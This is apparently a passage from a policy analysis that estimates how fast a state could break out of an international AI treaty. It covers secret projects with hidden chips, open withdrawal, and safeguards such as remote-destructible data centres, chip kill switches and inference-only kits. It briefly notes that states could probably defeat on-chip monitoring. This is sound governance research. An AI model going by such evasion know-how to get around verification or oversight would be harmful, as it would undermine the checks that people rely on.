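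The row for 4 × 10^28 FLOP uses one reader's figure for the computation behind Agent-5, a superintelligent system in the *AI 2027* scenario. If that figure were right, a project with the complete recipe would still need more than six years to follow it with today's methods. The figure comes from a fictional scenario, so it only illustrates how large the final training could be.

The size of the hidden stock is also very uncertain. *Covert AI Projects* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million H100e in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median is 1.5 million, before any allowance for detection.

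Under the AI Futures Project's sixfold rule, the median estimate of 1.5 million chips would do the 14 years of work in about six years. The low end of the interval for the number of chips gives roughly 29 years, and the high end gives just under four. The breakout time would stay above ten years only if the project attempting breakout ended up with fewer than about 770,000 chips, half the median.

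### How much work is left

MIRI's training times assume that a state starts with no model. But a state could keep models from before the treaty, so it is more useful to estimate how long the state would need to improve them.

Breakout time to superintelligence depends on how close the leading companies were to it when the treaty stopped them. One *AI 2040* author considers secret projects much more worrying if the deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion, for example after AI has automated coding. The same author thinks it would be safer still to start the deal well before it starts in the scenario.

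In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the second half of the distance takes only about three months. A secret project working 14 times more slowly than the leading company would need 21 years for the whole takeoff, but only about three and a half years for the second half.

The starting point may also move quickly. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If that is right, a treaty that took two years to negotiate would begin around that time, and a breakout time calculated from today's models would be far too long.

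### What a breakaway project could copy

The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up depends heavily on copying, while its estimate for a secret project depends on it much less. Kokotajlo concludes from China's reliance on American research that the United States could regulate its own companies first, since slowing them would slow China too.

The two estimates are compatible if the plan succeeds in making most legal AI progress come from larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot copy.

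A secret project could also redevelop the methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Under the treaty, only the chance of being caught would stop it. This route is slower than reading a paper, because the project would have to run the experiments on its own chips, but it does not depend on a leak.

### AI that speeds up the research

Simple chip arithmetic takes the pace of research as given. This is a reasonable approximation while people do most of the research, but it is less reliable under a treaty that lets everyone keep capable AI. MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing models, which a hidden team could use to look for better training methods.

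At Rahman's improvement rate of 50% a year, a cluster of 16 H100e would need 15.5 years to reach a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If AI made the hidden team's research twice as fast, so that it got two years of improvement in one, the same cluster would need 8.6 years.

The simulations include this effect but rely on guesses about its size for AI systems that do not exist yet. Kokotajlo imagines a later stage with a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. A secret project could run far fewer, and each would use chips that the project also needed for experiments. AI would therefore help the legal companies more than it helped the secret project, for as long as the treaty let those companies keep advancing.

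### Whether chips or ideas hold research back

Inspectors who find 98.5% of a country's chips take away most of a secret project's speed if research depends mainly on chips, but much less if it depends mainly on ideas.

One reader of *AI 2040* argued for the importance of ideas by comparing chips with the human brain. The reader assumed that simulating a brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. On that assumption, simulating 25 years of one person's brain activity would take about 8 × 10^23 operations, slightly less than MIRI's limit for a training run. A project with 500,000 H100e could perform that many operations in 66 minutes.

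If someone discovered a learning method as efficient as the brain's, limiting training runs and searching for hidden chips would give little protection. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to create such a method.

One of the scenario's authors replied that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare, and that they would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to find them under the deal. This answer is reassuring for any single year, but less so for a treaty that has to last for decades, because one such discovery would be enough to undermine it.

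A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario argued that some researchers outside the big companies are working on approaches for which large amounts of computing power are basically useless and will remain so for a few decades. Chip limits would not slow this work.

A newer estimate suggests that chips matter less today than they would during an intelligence explosion. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

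The company in their example now spends 64%, so the cap would cut its research computing power to less than a quarter of its current level. By the sixfold rule, research would run at about a third of its former speed, and two years of work would take six years. If the intelligence explosion is two years away, a one-year delay means the work would take only three years. This comparison is crude because companies would keep adding chips under the cap, but it fits the AI Futures Project's caveat about applying the rule to research today.

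A cap of this kind would also be easy to undo, because the chips needed for a breakout would already be running in the company's data centres. The company would only have to move them from serving customers back to research.

### Leaving openly

Breakout estimates based on hidden chips do not apply to a state that openly withdraws from the treaty, because it can take back its monitored data centres and use all its chips.

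The next table compares the two kinds of breakout at the start of the deal in *AI 2040*. It uses the scenario's world stock of 200 million H100e, of which China has about 33 million. The American figure assumes that the United States keeps its recent 72% share. The last column applies the sixfold rule to the year of work that the leading company had left.

| Breakout | Chips (H100e) | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Superintelligence |
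|---|---|---|---|
| China, in secret | 500,000 | 58 days | 14 years |
| China, openly | 33 million | 21 hours | 6–7 months |
| United States, openly | 144 million | 5 hours | 2 months |

These times leave out preparation, and a few months spent merging rival companies and reconnecting data centres could double or triple the estimates for open withdrawal. They also assume that the state has models as good as the leader's and stops serving customers. Nobody has tested the sixfold rule over such a wide range. Even so, an open withdrawal would clearly take months, while a secret project would take years.

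Breakout would be faster after a later withdrawal. The AI Futures Project covers the deal's decline in a separate supplement, *Deal Decline*. Kokotajlo thinks the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power by the time a deal broke down. By the sixfold rule, a takeoff that would once have taken a year would then take two months or ten days, respectively. Forethought's estimate for a collapse in 2033 is between the two, at about two weeks.

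If a government refused to cooperate with inspectors, the other governments would know immediately. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a treaty could treat such a refusal as a violation even if inspectors never found a forbidden training run. The other governments could then use the whole breakout time to respond, but that might be only weeks.

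### Keeping chips out of a departing state's hands

The main safeguard in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", is to build new data centres where the rival can easily destroy them. Kokotajlo, quoted by Rodriguez and Cox, says the aim is to return roughly to the situation before the deal. If the world's stock of compute had grown a hundredfold since the deal, the new data centres would hold 99% of it. By the sixfold rule, destroying them would lengthen a ten-day takeoff to about a year.

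But this would restore only the old number of chips, not the old models and methods. In the secret-project branch, as readers understood it, getting from the mid-2030s models to superintelligence takes about a year with 500,000 chips. By the sixfold rule, it would take about two weeks with the 33 million chips China had before the deal, or somewhat longer using the less efficient methods of that time.

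Many of those older chips would have worn out by then. If the treaty required their replacements to go abroad too, a departing state would have fewer working chips at home each year, which would strengthen the safeguard.

Placing data centres within a rival's reach could also tempt the rival to strike one in a dispute unrelated to AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target data centres.

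The kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention could work by making each chip stop unless it received a fresh code from the rival every few weeks. Governments might be more willing to use a switch than to bomb a data centre, because they could reverse the shutdown.

The weakness is that the departing state has the chips and may have had years to study them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around monitoring features built into chips, or devices attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. A switch would need at least as much protection, since the owner would have even more reason to defeat it. Baker and colleagues add that insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

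They also recommend caution with any monitoring tool that can also be used for enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve its use. This would make it harder for one government to shut down another's data centres during a trade dispute, but it would also slow the response. A week-long approval process would use up half of a two-week takeoff.

A less drastic safeguard would restrict data centres to running finished models, which engineers call inference. Rodriguez and Cox list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the devices that engineers should be developing. A departing state would have to remove the kits, perhaps from millions of chips, before it could train anything. In the meantime, it could still use the chips to run AI models that do research.

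The time each of these safeguards would add depends on how quickly a determined state could defeat it, and nobody can measure that until working versions exist.

### What the estimates have in common

A few small groups produced most of these estimates, and they often use each other's numbers. Gan's starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, so the two estimates of about a year rest on a single judgement. Most of the data on chip sales, smuggling and the gap between countries come from Epoch AI. Agreement between two of the estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

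The estimates also can't be checked against an observed case, because no state has broken an AI treaty and no leader has stopped to let a follower catch up. Nuclear analysts faced a similar problem with Iran, but inspectors could count its centrifuges and weigh its uranium. For a secret AI project, the most important input to the estimate is how much a shortage of chips slows research, and nobody can yet measure that for research done mostly by AI.

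Most of the authors also want an international agreement. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* primarily a recommendation but says the effects it depicts are predictions. One of those effects is a long breakout time for secret projects, which makes the recommended deal look safer. Supporters of stricter treaties have an incentive to estimate short breakout times, which strengthen the case for tighter limits. It is therefore hard to guess the direction of any bias from an author's politics.

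According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project authors put the chance of something like their plan happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. Critics have started to examine the plan in detail. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that trying to carry it out would fail to achieve its authors' own goals. There is still no rival model of secret projects built by people who do not already support a treaty.

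The best reply to these criticisms is that when an estimate's assumptions are explicit, other people can correct it. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story of their success, and that critics should judge its plan against existing alternatives. Larsen notes that nobody has worked through a competing plan in comparable depth, and wants more people to try. The group is considering prizes for useful follow-up research.

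This reply is convincing for observable inputs. Anyone who thinks China could hide 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000 can change the estimate from 14 years to six with one line of arithmetic, and better records of sales and smuggling would show which number is closer. The effect of scarce chips on research is harder to pin down. A company could learn something by giving similar teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, but the results would describe research as people do it now.
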